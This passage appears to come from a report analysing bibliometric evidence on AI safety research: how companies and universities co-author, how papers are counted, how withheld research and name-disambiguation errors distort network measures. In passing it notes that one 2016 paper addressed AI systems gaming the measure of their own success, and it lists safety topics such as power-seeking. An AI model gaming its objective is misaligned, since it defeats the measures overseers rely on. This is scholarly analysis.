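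Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they warn that their sample probably understates the companies' impact as a result. Meta's 64 papers are therefore not comparable with OpenAI's 64.

### How often companies and universities write together

In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities. This agrees with the low centrality of companies in the 200-paper network, but they give no number and don't say how much co-authorship they expected. They add that experts constantly move between universities and companies, so the two groups may be more closely connected than their joint papers suggest.

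Fractional counting reduces the companies' 383 safety papers to 255, or 67 percent, so about a third of the authorship belongs to people outside the credited company. It reduces the universities' total from 795 to 438, so outsiders account for about 45 percent of the authorship.

Companies seem to rely more on their own staff than universities do, but they still collaborate considerably with outsiders. These co-authors could be at nonprofits, other companies or universities that Strauss and colleagues left out. A company might work with twenty European universities and still co-write almost no papers with the six universities in their study.

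The totals also allow a comparison with the companies' other research, which helps show whether they are unusually insular when they work on safety. Their 2,157 other papers on generative AI count as 1,272, or 59 percent, when each is weighted by company staff's share of the authorship. (The study labels these as all generative AI papers, but they must exclude the safety papers, since the two groups only add up to 9,439 if they don't overlap.) The equivalent figure for safety papers is 67 percent. The difference is modest, and the mix of companies could explain it, since Anthropic and OpenAI may contribute a larger share of the safety papers and may also write more of their papers without outsiders.

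Counting each author under only one institution hides some connections between universities and companies. If a Berkeley professor also works at Google DeepMind and lists both on a paper, the professor counts for only one of them. Researchers with joint appointments are probably among those who connect the two groups most closely. Strauss and colleagues could easily include them by using the data they already have to count papers with at least one affiliation from each group.

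### An inventory of 80 company papers

Strauss and colleagues took some of their website data from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which lists the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

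The study included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. The paper also had to help developers build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, which excluded most research on bias, policy and the effects of AI already in use. Under these narrower rules, the study found 80 papers.

| Subject | Papers |
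|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 |

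Two subjects account for 50 of the 80 papers. The companies also specialise. Anthropic wrote about two thirds of the three companies' published interpretability papers. It wrote 12 of 17, according to the discussion of that subject, although the list has 19 (the smaller number may date from an earlier version, which wrongly left out some papers).

That lead depends partly on what counts as a paper. Commenting on *IAPS*, Stein-Perlman's (2024) LessWrong post about the inventory, the Google DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy pointed out that his team had written posts of a similar standard to Anthropic's "Circuit Updates". Delaney and colleagues had counted the updates but not his team's posts. One of them replied that Anthropic called the updates papers on its website, and that they had let each company decide what counted as a paper. This approach avoids judging the quality of each post, but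 it lets a company raise its count by relabelling its work.

The commenters also disagreed about what the total meant. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea thought it was strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the leading companies, because the total was tiny compared with everything else published in the same period. Ryan Greenblatt replied that counting papers was not a good strategy, though he thought research outside the companies had probably produced more safety progress in total. Stein-Perlman also called counting papers crude, because it ignores quality and can miss valuable work that never becomes a paper.

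Greenblatt is right about the method, because comparing 80 papers chosen under strict rules with everything on a preprint server will always make the companies' output look small. The inventory could measure the companies' share only if Delaney and colleagues applied the same rules to nonprofits and universities.

### More recent counts

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, extends the record to the end of 2025. It draws on 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. These publications cover all subjects, and a language model estimated from their titles which were about safety.

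The share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author calls Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise, but suggests that its product teams may have begun to publish more. For example, a company that went from 8 safety posts out of 10 to 20 out of 40 would have more than doubled its safety output while its safety share fell from 80 to 50 percent.

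The totals for the three companies are not comparable, as the author acknowledges, because an entry in a paper index is easier to get than a post on a company's front page. OpenAI's total alone differs by a factor of almost three depending on whether the count uses an archive of papers or a blog. In May 2023, Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported that an archive on OpenAI's website listed 161 research papers since 2016. The blog post covers more than two further years but has only 59 items.

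### Research that companies withhold or delay

These counts leave out research that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may keep safety research private because publishing it can help competitors build better models or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, and that sometimes researchers don't want to write a paper. They expect robustness research to be especially likely to stay private and interpretability research to be relatively safe to publish. The 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers in their inventory may therefore reflect what the companies were willing to release more than what they worked on.

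Reports of tighter publication rules go back several years. Fox Business, citing the Washington Post, reported that Google would release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products. In February 2024, Albergotti wrote in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that leading companies were asking employees to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told him that big companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked, a change that would not show up in a count of papers.

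The most detailed reports concern Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the Financial Times described stricter vetting of research there, citing seven current and former staff scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Fortune, 2026). Researchers also told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

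These reports rest largely on unnamed sources and mostly concern AI research in general. But finding weaknesses in models is a large part of safety research, so the last claim matters here if it is accurate. There is also a little direct evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers its author knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

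Companies can also influence what outsiders publish about their models. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

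Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was only redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If agreements like these stop or shorten reports, the evaluators' published output will understate their work too.

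Companies don't always delay publication for commercial reasons. OpenAI has kept a 1,147-page mathematical proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This is not safety research, but it shows that a company can announce a result and get attention for it without publishing anything that a database can count.

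### Why less publishing can look like less concentration

If Google DeepMind had released only half of its papers on generative AI, and this had also halved its citations, its share of citations would have fallen from 35 to 21 percent, with everything else in the table unchanged. The companies' share would have fallen from 60 to 52 percent, and the Herfindahl index from 0.17 to 0.11. The research would look less concentrated by all three measures, although the company would have the same staff and results. Knowledge would be more concentrated, because fewer people outside the company would have access to half of its work.

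Withholding research can also make a company look more committed to safety. A company that writes 100 papers, 10 of them on safety, has a safety share of 10 percent if it publishes them all and 18 percent if it withholds half of the other 90. This effect could at least partly explain OpenAI's rising share and the gap that Strauss and colleagues found between companies, where 16 percent of generative AI research is about safety, and universities, where 12 percent is.

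The effect on a co-authorship network depends on which papers a company withholds. Suppose a company has written ten papers, four with a different university each and six with only its own staff. If it withholds half of each kind, it loses two of its four university partners from the network and looks more isolated than it is. But academics need publications for their careers and may refuse to join a project they can't publish. If the company therefore releases all four joint papers and only three of the others, the share with outside authors rises from 40 to 57 percent, and the company looks more open than it is.

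Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may have published less for competitive reasons, and that its work on the Gemini models also drew it away from pure research. But publications also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no such product to protect. Some of the drop may be due to papers that hadn't yet been added to the database.

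An embargo adds a similar distortion. If a company delays all its papers by six months, a study that ends on a fixed date misses the company's last six months of work. That is about a tenth of the period that Strauss and colleagues cover and a fifth of the period in the inventory. The papers the study does include have also had less time to collect citations. The company's output will seem to dip when the embargo begins and then recover, even if its researchers keep working at the same pace.

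## Author lists and career moves from 2016 to 2026

When frontier companies began to publish safety research, their staff might have connected the field more closely by writing papers with academics, or formed separate clusters in the co-authorship network by writing mostly with colleagues. To find out which happened, an analyst would have to map the network separately for each period of a few years and compare the results.

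No published study of AI safety seems to have built separate networks for different periods. The 200-paper study puts eleven years of papers into one network, and Roytburg and Miller do the same with papers from 2020 to 2025. Both corpora would be hard to split by period, because the first has only about 18 papers a year and the second starts after Google and OpenAI had begun publishing safety research.

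The remaining evidence consists of individual papers, the careers of their authors, and studies of AI research in general. The papers and careers illustrate how a certain kind of author list or career move changes a network, but a handful of famous papers can't establish a trend.

### Five author lists

The table applies the measures from earlier sections to five well-known papers. The last two columns give the total weight of the links between a paper's authors, using Newman's formula and the one in *What holds AI safety together?*

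| Paper | Who wrote it | Authors | Links between authors | Total weight, Newman | Total weight, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Google, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | 6 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) | Mainly OpenAI and DeepMind | 6 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| *Constitutional AI* (2022) | Anthropic | 51 | 1,275 | 25.5 | 180 |
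| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) | Companies, universities and nonprofits | 29 | 406 | 14.5 | 77 |
| Paper on an intelligence explosion (2026) | Companies, universities and others | 22 | 231 | 11 | 50 |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems, such as how to stop an AI system from gaming the measure of its own success. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and the other three gave Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI as their affiliations. Of the 15 links between authors, three are inside Google and 12 are between institutions. Those 12 connect every pair of the four institutions, making six links in the institutional network.

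Those six links look alike, but the institutions probably had different roles. In the Google blog post *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the paper a collaboration among scientists at all four institutions. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) described it as led by Google Brain researchers, which fits the title page, where Amodei and Olah, both at Google, are listed as equal contributors. Stanford and OpenAI are linked as if they had set up a project together, but Google's researchers may have invited each separately.

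The credit each institution receives also depends on the counting rule. Full counting gives each institution one paper, fractional counting gives Google half a paper and the others a sixth each, and first-author counting gives Google the whole paper.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained AI systems on people's judgements about which of two short clips showed better behaviour. It linked OpenAI to DeepMind, a competitor. Five years later, *Constitutional AI* introduced a way to train a chatbot to follow a written list of principles. All 51 of its authors were at Anthropic, so it adds no links to the institutional network, although it has 85 times as many links between authors as *Concrete Problems*.

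A different choice of papers could show the companies moving from writing alone to collaborating with outsiders, instead of the other way around. Google and OpenAI wrote plenty of papers on their own in 2016 and 2017, and the later *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of unsolved questions about how models work internally, has authors from companies, universities and nonprofits.

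There is better evidence that companies' author lists have grown. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 for *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. Papers written only by company staff averaged 4.6 authors in 2021 and 7.7 in 2025, while the average for university-only papers rose from 3.8 to 4.8.

These averages understate the effect on a network, because the number of links between co-authors grows with roughly the square of the number of authors. For a paper with an average number of authors, links rose from about 8 to 26 at companies and from 5 to 9 at universities. In an unweighted author network, company researchers would seem to have become much better connected, even if they never wrote with anyone outside their company.

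A few papers with very long author lists probably account for much of this growth. Maganur and Kejriwal's standard error for company papers in 2025 implies a standard deviation of about 24 authors, three times the average. The typical company team may have grown only a little.

### A joint statement with 22 authors

On 28 September 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues. They discussed the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and compress years of progress into months, and asked governments to supervise companies more closely, develop ways to slow such an acceleration, and prepare emergency plans.

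The paper has 22 authors, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. In a co-authorship network, the paper creates 231 links (22 × 21 / 2), one for each pair of authors, and gives each author up to 21 new co-authors. Someone who wrote only three-author papers, always with new people, would need 11 papers to gain that many.

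People can co-author a paper like this without running an experiment together or sharing data. Much of its evidence comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published about their own work. However, Pachocki and Clark are as directly connected in the network as two people who spent a year on the same project.

The number of institutional links depends on how an analyst treats the affiliations. Six of the authors show this: Pachocki, Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the philosopher Hilary Greaves of Oxford, the economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and Dawn Song. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) lists Song as both a Berkeley researcher and Meta's vice president of AI research.

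| How the analyst treats the six authors | Institutions | Links between institutions | Links between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song counts for Berkeley and Meta | 7 | 21 | 6 |
| Song counts for Berkeley only | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Song counts for Meta only | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Affiliations don't count, since all wrote in a personal capacity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is a good case for the last row. The authors stressed that they were giving their own views, so a link between OpenAI and Anthropic would suggest a collaboration that neither company entered into. But analysts who take affiliations from a database usually can't tell when someone writes in a personal capacity.

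Newman's weighting reduces the problem but does not remove it. Each of the 231 links has a weight of 1/21, or about 0.05, compared with 0.2 for a link from *Concrete Problems* and 1 for a link from a two-author paper. If distance is defined as 1 divided by the weight, few shortest paths would run through the statement when its authors had other connections. But if the statement were the only connection between two groups, every path between them would still run through it.

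A researcher could mark statements, surveys and research agendas by hand and run the analysis with and without them. In a corpus of 200 papers, this would take an afternoon. It would be better than dropping every paper with many authors, which would also remove large experiments. If the companies were much further apart in the network without the marked papers, most of their apparent collaboration would be agreement on what the problems are.

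That agreement is interesting because the same warning means more from senior people at rival companies than from colleagues. A network of joint statements could help researchers study it, as long as nobody mistakes that network for one of joint research.

### What happens when authors change jobs

Paul Christiano gave Berkeley as his affiliation on *Concrete Problems*. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, which he still advises, from 2024 to 2026. His main job now is leading the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment. He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee.

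In a network that links any two institutions where the same person has worked or studied, Christiano's career would create six links among Berkeley, OpenAI, the government agency and the Alignment Research Center, even if the four had never run a joint project. A co-authorship network would show such a connection only if he wrote with former colleagues after leaving or listed several affiliations on one paper. A paper he wrote alone, listing the agency, the Center and the OpenAI Foundation, would produce three institutional links and no links between authors.

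Moves can also erase institutional links. Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems* while Christiano was at Berkeley and Amodei was at Google, so their collaboration linked the two institutions. They also co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* a year later, but by then both were at OpenAI, so their collaboration counted as internal. John Schulman, another *Concrete Problems* author, was already there. If all six authors had written a second paper together at that point and the other three hadn't moved, it would have connected three institutions instead of four, with three links between them instead of six.

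Half of the people on this four-institution paper had the same employer within about a year. The institutional network is therefore a doubtful guide to independence, because it shows the paper as the work of people with four different employers.

Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and *Constitutional AI* lists both as authors. They worked at the same institution for each paper, first Google and then Anthropic, so their co-authorship did not link two institutions. It does connect the two author lists. In a network of only these two papers, which have 55 different authors, the 49 other people on *Constitutional AI* can reach the four others on *Concrete Problems* only through Amodei or Olah. That makes 49 × 4 = 196 pairs, each with two equally short paths, one through each of them, so Amodei and Olah each have a betweenness of 98 and everyone else has 0.

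In the author network, people at Anthropic are therefore two steps from people who were at Berkeley, Stanford and OpenAI when they wrote *Concrete Problems*. The institutional network has no link between Anthropic and any of those three institutions. Bridging authors could hold the field together through such links, as *What holds AI safety together?* proposes. However, a network that pools the years counts the 2016 link in full, whether or not its co-authors have worked together since.

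Some moves do not show up in author lists. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and left Anthropic about six months later, which is less time than many papers take. Jacob Steinhardt, who was at Stanford in 2016, became a professor at Berkeley. Berkeley lost one of the paper's authors and gained another, so a list of institutions would show no change.

Moves from universities to companies were already common before the recent growth of frontier companies. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki and colleagues traced these moves through the affiliations on researchers' papers and found a growing flow into industry. This trend could either raise or lower the number of co-authorship links between companies and universities. The number should rise if academics who move keep writing with former colleagues, but fall if a company hires whole groups of collaborators,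 because their later papers become internal to the company.

### Collaboration that leaves no joint paper

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly released models with their own safety evaluations and published the results in separate reports. This was a more direct collaboration than a joint statement by two of their employees, since each company let the other look for faults in its products. Because the reports were separate, a co-authorship network does not show the collaboration. A single report signed by ten people from each company would have added 100 links between Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

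Governments and companies also work together under contracts. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, covering research, testing and evaluation. The US AI Safety Institute is the earlier name of the agency where Christiano was head of safety. OpenAI and the institute were therefore connected by a formal agreement and by Christiano, who had worked at both, and neither connection depended on a joint paper. The agreement alone doesn't show how much research followed.

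Ties to funders are even harder to see. When *Concrete Problems* came out, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy announced that four of the paper's authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the organisation. At most three of the four were at Google, so people from at least two of the paper's institutions had ties to the same funder. An analyst judging the authors' independence would need this information, but their names and affiliations don't show it.

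Joint evaluations, agreements and advisers could each form a separate layer of a network. Anthropic and OpenAI would then be linked in the evaluation layer even if their staff had never written a paper together. Adding the links from different layers together would be a mistake, since there is no obvious way to decide how many co-authored papers a testing agreement is worth.

### How often companies and universities write together in AI generally

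Larger studies of AI research do follow collaboration from year to year. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, took affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers because databases often omit them. The papers appeared between 2010 and 2023 at two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Software matched the affiliations to a register of research institutions, and people checked 1,842 names that three automatic methods had classified differently.

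There were 1,919 papers with authors from both companies and academia, or 9 percent of the total. The share was flat until about 2017, rose to a peak around 2020 or 2021, and then fell. Academics were first authors on about 80 percent of the joint papers in most years.

Only nine percent of papers at these conferences had both academic and company authors, mainly because most had no company authors. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted 18,353 papers without a company author, which leaves at most 277 that companies wrote alone. So at least 87 percent of the papers with a company author also had an academic author.

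The figure is lower in other corpora but still above half. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that 60 percent of AI preprints with company authors also had an author from an educational institution. The companies' most frequent partners were elite American universities. The figure is about 75 percent among the preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal collected.

Yet Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that collaboration between companies and academia is "suppressed". They base this on an index that divides the observed share of joint papers by the share expected if authors were mixed at random. If a fraction p of all authors are at companies and the rest are academics, a random paper with k authors includes both kinds with probability

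1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Their counts and average team sizes give a p of about 0.28. A five-author paper would then have an 81 percent chance of being joint. The observed share is usually between 15 and 25 percent, so the index is only 0.23 to 0.37.

But researchers mostly write with people in their own group, so almost any two sets of institutions would have an index below 1, the figure expected if co-authors were chosen at random from the whole field. Splitting universities alphabetically into two sets would probably also give an index below 1. A more useful benchmark would be how often researchers at different universities write together.

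Missing affiliations also lower the index. About a third of the preprints have no identifiable type of institution. The main calculation counts these as papers without collaboration in the observed share, but treats their authors like all others in the expected share. When Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these preprints from each year by hand and reassigned the rest in the same proportions, the index rose to between 0.33 and 0.47.

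The reassignment also changes the trend, as these percentages calculated from their counts show.

| Year | Joint papers, share of all preprints | Joint papers after reassignment | Papers with company authors that also have academics, after reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20% | 27% | 75% |
| 2022 | 22% | 27% | 76% |
| 2023 | 21% | 25% | 77% |
| 2024 | 19% | 25% | 72% |
| 2025 | 17% | 28% | 76% |

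In the original figures, collaboration seems to decline after 2022, but after reassignment it ends slightly higher than it began. Neither change is convincing. Only 50 papers were checked for 2025, so the reassigned figure of 28 percent for that year has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The original figure of 17 percent is too low, partly because the data for December were incomplete. The safest reading is that collaboration grew about as fast as AI research as a whole.

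The trend also varies by subject. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the share of machine learning papers written with industry fell to 11 percent in 2020–2024, while the share in computer vision rose quickly. The share in web search and information retrieval stayed between 40 and 60 percent throughout. The study suggests that companies collaborated less in machine learning because they had built their own research teams. This is plausible, but large companies also built teams in computer vision, where the share rose.

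*A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (2023) ranked organisations by how many others they had collaborated with, and the result closely resembles the 200-paper safety network. The top 20 consisted of 14 universities, four technology companies and two research institutes. The organisations at the centre stayed fairly constant in later years, while new ones joined at the edges. If universities are also the best-connected institutions in language model research, their central position in AI safety needs no explanation specific to safety. New companies can also enter without displacing the universities already there.

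### Why safety research may differ

These studies mostly cover different companies. At AAAI and IJCAI, Microsoft's research lab in Asia had 612 joint papers and the Chinese company Alibaba had 544, while Google had 57. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten leading companies. The fall in collaboration after 2021 may therefore reflect changes at Microsoft, Alibaba and their partners more than at the companies that publish most of the landmark safety papers.

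Their university partners differ as well. Yamauchi and Katsurai rank Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Peking highest. They describe nine of the ten leading academic institutions as Chinese, but the correct number is eight, because Nanyang Technological University is in Singapore. Carnegie Mellon is the only American one. The elite universities at the centre of the 200-paper network may have quite different arrangements with companies.

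Dividing institutions into companies and academia is a particular problem for AI safety, where nonprofits and fellowship programmes do much of the research. Yamauchi and Katsurai count every institution as academic unless their register lists it as a company, so a paper by Anthropic and a nonprofit would count as collaboration between industry and academia. Maganur and Kejriwal have no category for nonprofits, and their instructions let the language model mark a web address ending in ".org" as unknown. The same paper might count as written by a company alone, because the model would recognise only Anthropic.

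Companies also have different reasons to work with outsiders on safety research. A company that wants people to believe its safety claims has a reason to invite academics or nonprofits to test them, which it doesn't have when it improves an advertising system. But the same research can reveal weaknesses the company would prefer to keep private. Companies could therefore write with outsiders more or less often on safety than on other subjects, depending on which consideration matters more. The figure of about 75 percent for AI preprints provides a basis for comparison. A count of outside co-authors in the 200-paper corpus would be more informative if it split the papers at Anthropic's founding in 2021 and counted nonprofits separately.

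## Errors in names, affiliations and coverage

All of these studies rely on records of who wrote each paper and where they worked, but some records are wrong and some papers have none. When a database confuses two authors, the number of papers credited to each institution usually stays the same, but someone with a single paper can appear to be one of the most important connections in the field. Errors in names therefore distort findings about bridging authors the most. Wrong affiliations and missing papers distort rankings of institutions more than errors in names do.

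### How author disambiguation works

Author disambiguation, the process of deciding which names on papers belong to the same person, can wrongly merge two people into one or split one person into two. Most systems start by grouping similar names to avoid comparing every name with every other. Within each group, they compare the papers' co-authors, affiliations, topics and any identifying numbers, then sort the papers into clusters, one for each supposed person.

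Kim and Diesner (2015), in *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, used a name-matching method simple enough to work through by hand. They treated two names as a possible match if they were identical, if one could be an abbreviation of the other (such as "J. L. Smith" and "John Smith"), or if they differed only slightly, for example by a nickname or a missing space. They then assigned points to each possible match.

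| Evidence that two names belong to one person | Points |
|---|---|
| A shared co-author whose full name matches | 1.0 each |
| A shared co-author who matches only by initials | 0.3 each |
| Similar addresses | Share of the words in the shorter address that also appear in the other |
| The same postcode | 0.5 |
| The same email name, ignoring the part after the @ | 1.0 |

Two identical names counted as one person if the pair scored above 0.5 points, and two different names if it scored above 0.75. For example, "J. Smith" and "John Smith" would score 0.7 if they had one co-author who matched only by initials (0.3) and shared two of the five words in the shorter address (0.4). That is just below the threshold, and Kim and Diesner checked such borderline cases by hand. They also had to resolve contradictions, as when A matched both B and C but B and C didn't match each other.

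Much of this would be unnecessary if every paper carried its authors' ORCID numbers, which come from a registry where researchers maintain their own publication records. But *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, had ORCID numbers for only about 56 percent of its author–paper pairs. It also found that OpenAlex had sometimes attached a number to the wrong author.

The large databases use variations on the same method. OpenAlex assigns identifiers automatically from names, publication records and citations, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. Semantic Scholar's system, S2AND, uses a trained model to estimate how likely two papers are to share an author, then clusters the papers. DBLP adds numbers to names that several people are known to share. Scopus also assigns identifiers automatically but gives its author profiles more editorial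 attention than OpenAlex does, according to Porter (2026) in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*.

### How often databases get authors wrong

Porter compared OpenAlex with Dimensions, another large database, using ORCID records and the publication records of 30 research institutions.

| Test | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers split across several identifiers | 35.1% | 19.6% |
| Identifiers linked to more than 40 institutions | 137,947 | 4,166 |
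| Profiles with too many papers | 39.2% | 12.9% |
| Profiles with too few papers | 23.3% | 9.9% |
| Papers that the researcher's institution had confirmed | 50.4% | 69.6% |

Porter works at Digital Science, the company that owns Dimensions, so the comparison is not neutral. The last row is the least convincing because the institutions keep their records in a system that can use Dimensions to suggest papers to researchers, while OpenAlex is not among its documented sources. Also, some unconfirmed papers are real, but the institution hadn't recorded them yet.

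The count of identifiers with more than 40 institutions doesn't depend on those records, and hardly anyone works at 40 institutions in one career. The rows on profile size don't depend on them either. Porter took a profile's correct size to be the number of papers on which the author's ORCID record and the other database agreed. The percentages for the two databases come from different groups of authors, so they aren't directly comparable. But Dimensions had about as many profiles that were too large as too small, whereas OpenAlex had far more that were too large, as one would expect if it often merges different people into one profile.

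OpenAlex can also split an author's record when they publish something new. Porter examined the papers that Dimensions had added over a year to reliable researcher profiles. OpenAlex credited only 79 percent of these papers to the same researcher. Two thirds of the rest were under a newly created identifier, which usually had three papers or fewer. This is a particular problem for a field as young as AI safety. More than 80 percent of the documents that Azmi and colleagues found in Scopus date from 2021 or later.

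*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) reports more favourable results. In information electronics, the closest to AI of the three fields it covers, more than 90 percent of a scholar's papers appeared under the right identifier. But the benchmark included only papers that were published in leading journals and had the scholar as corresponding author, and much AI safety research appears at conferences or as preprints.

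These error rates don't apply directly to Roytburg and Miller's network, whose names come from other databases. But anyone who follows the advice to map a much larger corpus can expect similar rates if they use OpenAlex, which is free and covers most of the literature.

### What matching by initials does to a network

Many older studies skipped most of this work and treated everyone with the same surname and initials as one person. Kim and Diesner measured the resulting errors on 30,667 papers from 2012, which covered five scientific fields and one general journal. They built each network by matching author names with their own points system, then rebuilt it using surnames and initials alone. The points system made some errors, but it reproduced at least 92 percent of the author identities they had established by hand among the most ambiguous names.

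The results for computer science are the most relevant to AI safety.

| Computer science, 2012 | Careful matching | All initials | First initial only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 15,932 | 14,744 | 12,646 |
| Links | 33,391 | 33,456 | 33,138 |
| Share of authors in the giant component | 10% | 37% | 47% |
| Average shortest path | 11.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
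| Degree assortativity | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Real top ten by number of co-authors who stay in the top ten | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Merging different people into one author barely changes the number of links, but it joins the wrong people. Each merged author connects unrelated groups, so the giant component grows and paths become shorter. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two co-authors of the same person have also written together, falls because the co-authors of two different people usually haven't. When Kim and Diesner used only the first initial, the giant component in biology grew from less than 1 percent of the authors to 49 percent, which would make a fragmented field look well connected.

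Newman also matched authors by initials. He assumed that using only the first initial would give too few authors and using all initials too many, so the real number would lie between the two counts. In all six of Kim and Diesner's datasets, the real number was higher than both counts. Even matching on all initials merged different people far more often than it split one person into several.

Most of the mistakes involved Asian names. In computer science, people with Asian surnames made up 32 percent of all authors but 85 percent of those the all-initials method misidentified. By these figures, the method misidentified about 35 percent of authors with Asian surnames and 3 percent of everyone else.

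Chinese and Korean names are hard to tell apart because a few surnames cover a large part of the population and different names can look identical in the Latin alphabet. Similar spelling is also a less reliable sign of a match, since a system can usually treat "Bjorn" and "Bjoern" as the same name, but Li and Liu are different surnames. For example, the all-initials method credited "Li, X. L." with 18 computer science papers, of which 13 were by Xuelong Li and five by three other people.

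Using full names reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* points out that OpenAlex has a profile for a Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications. One person would have to publish a paper every day for 52 years to reach that total, so the profile probably combines the work of several people.

In AI safety, false bridges are therefore likely to be more common among researchers with Chinese and Korean names. The most productive authors in the Scopus corpus include "Huang, X.", "Zhao, X.", "Liu, Z." and "Jiang, Y." Scopus may have separated these people correctly, but readers can't tell from a surname and an initial. Leaving out ambiguous names would be worse, because it would remove many real researchers, mostly from China and Korea.

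### Why bridging authors are the most sensitive finding

In the four-paper example, Cal and Dee have the highest betweenness because they connect Lab L to everyone else. The table shows what happens if an analyst splits Dee into two people, one for each paper, or merges Ana and Fay.

| Author | Betweenness, correct names | Dee split in two | Ana and Fay merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 1.5 (as one person with Fay) |
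| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Dee | 6 | 0 for each half | 0.5 |
| Eli | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 | 1.5 (as one person with Ana) |

Splitting Dee into separate nodes cuts the network in two. Dee, who connected the two parts, drops out of the ranking, and Cal and Eli lose most of their betweenness.

Merging Ana and Fay creates a false bridge between the two ends of the network. Two people with one paper each, who may never have met, become a single author who ties with Cal for first place. Dee's betweenness falls from 6 to 0.5 because most shortest paths no longer have to go through Dee.

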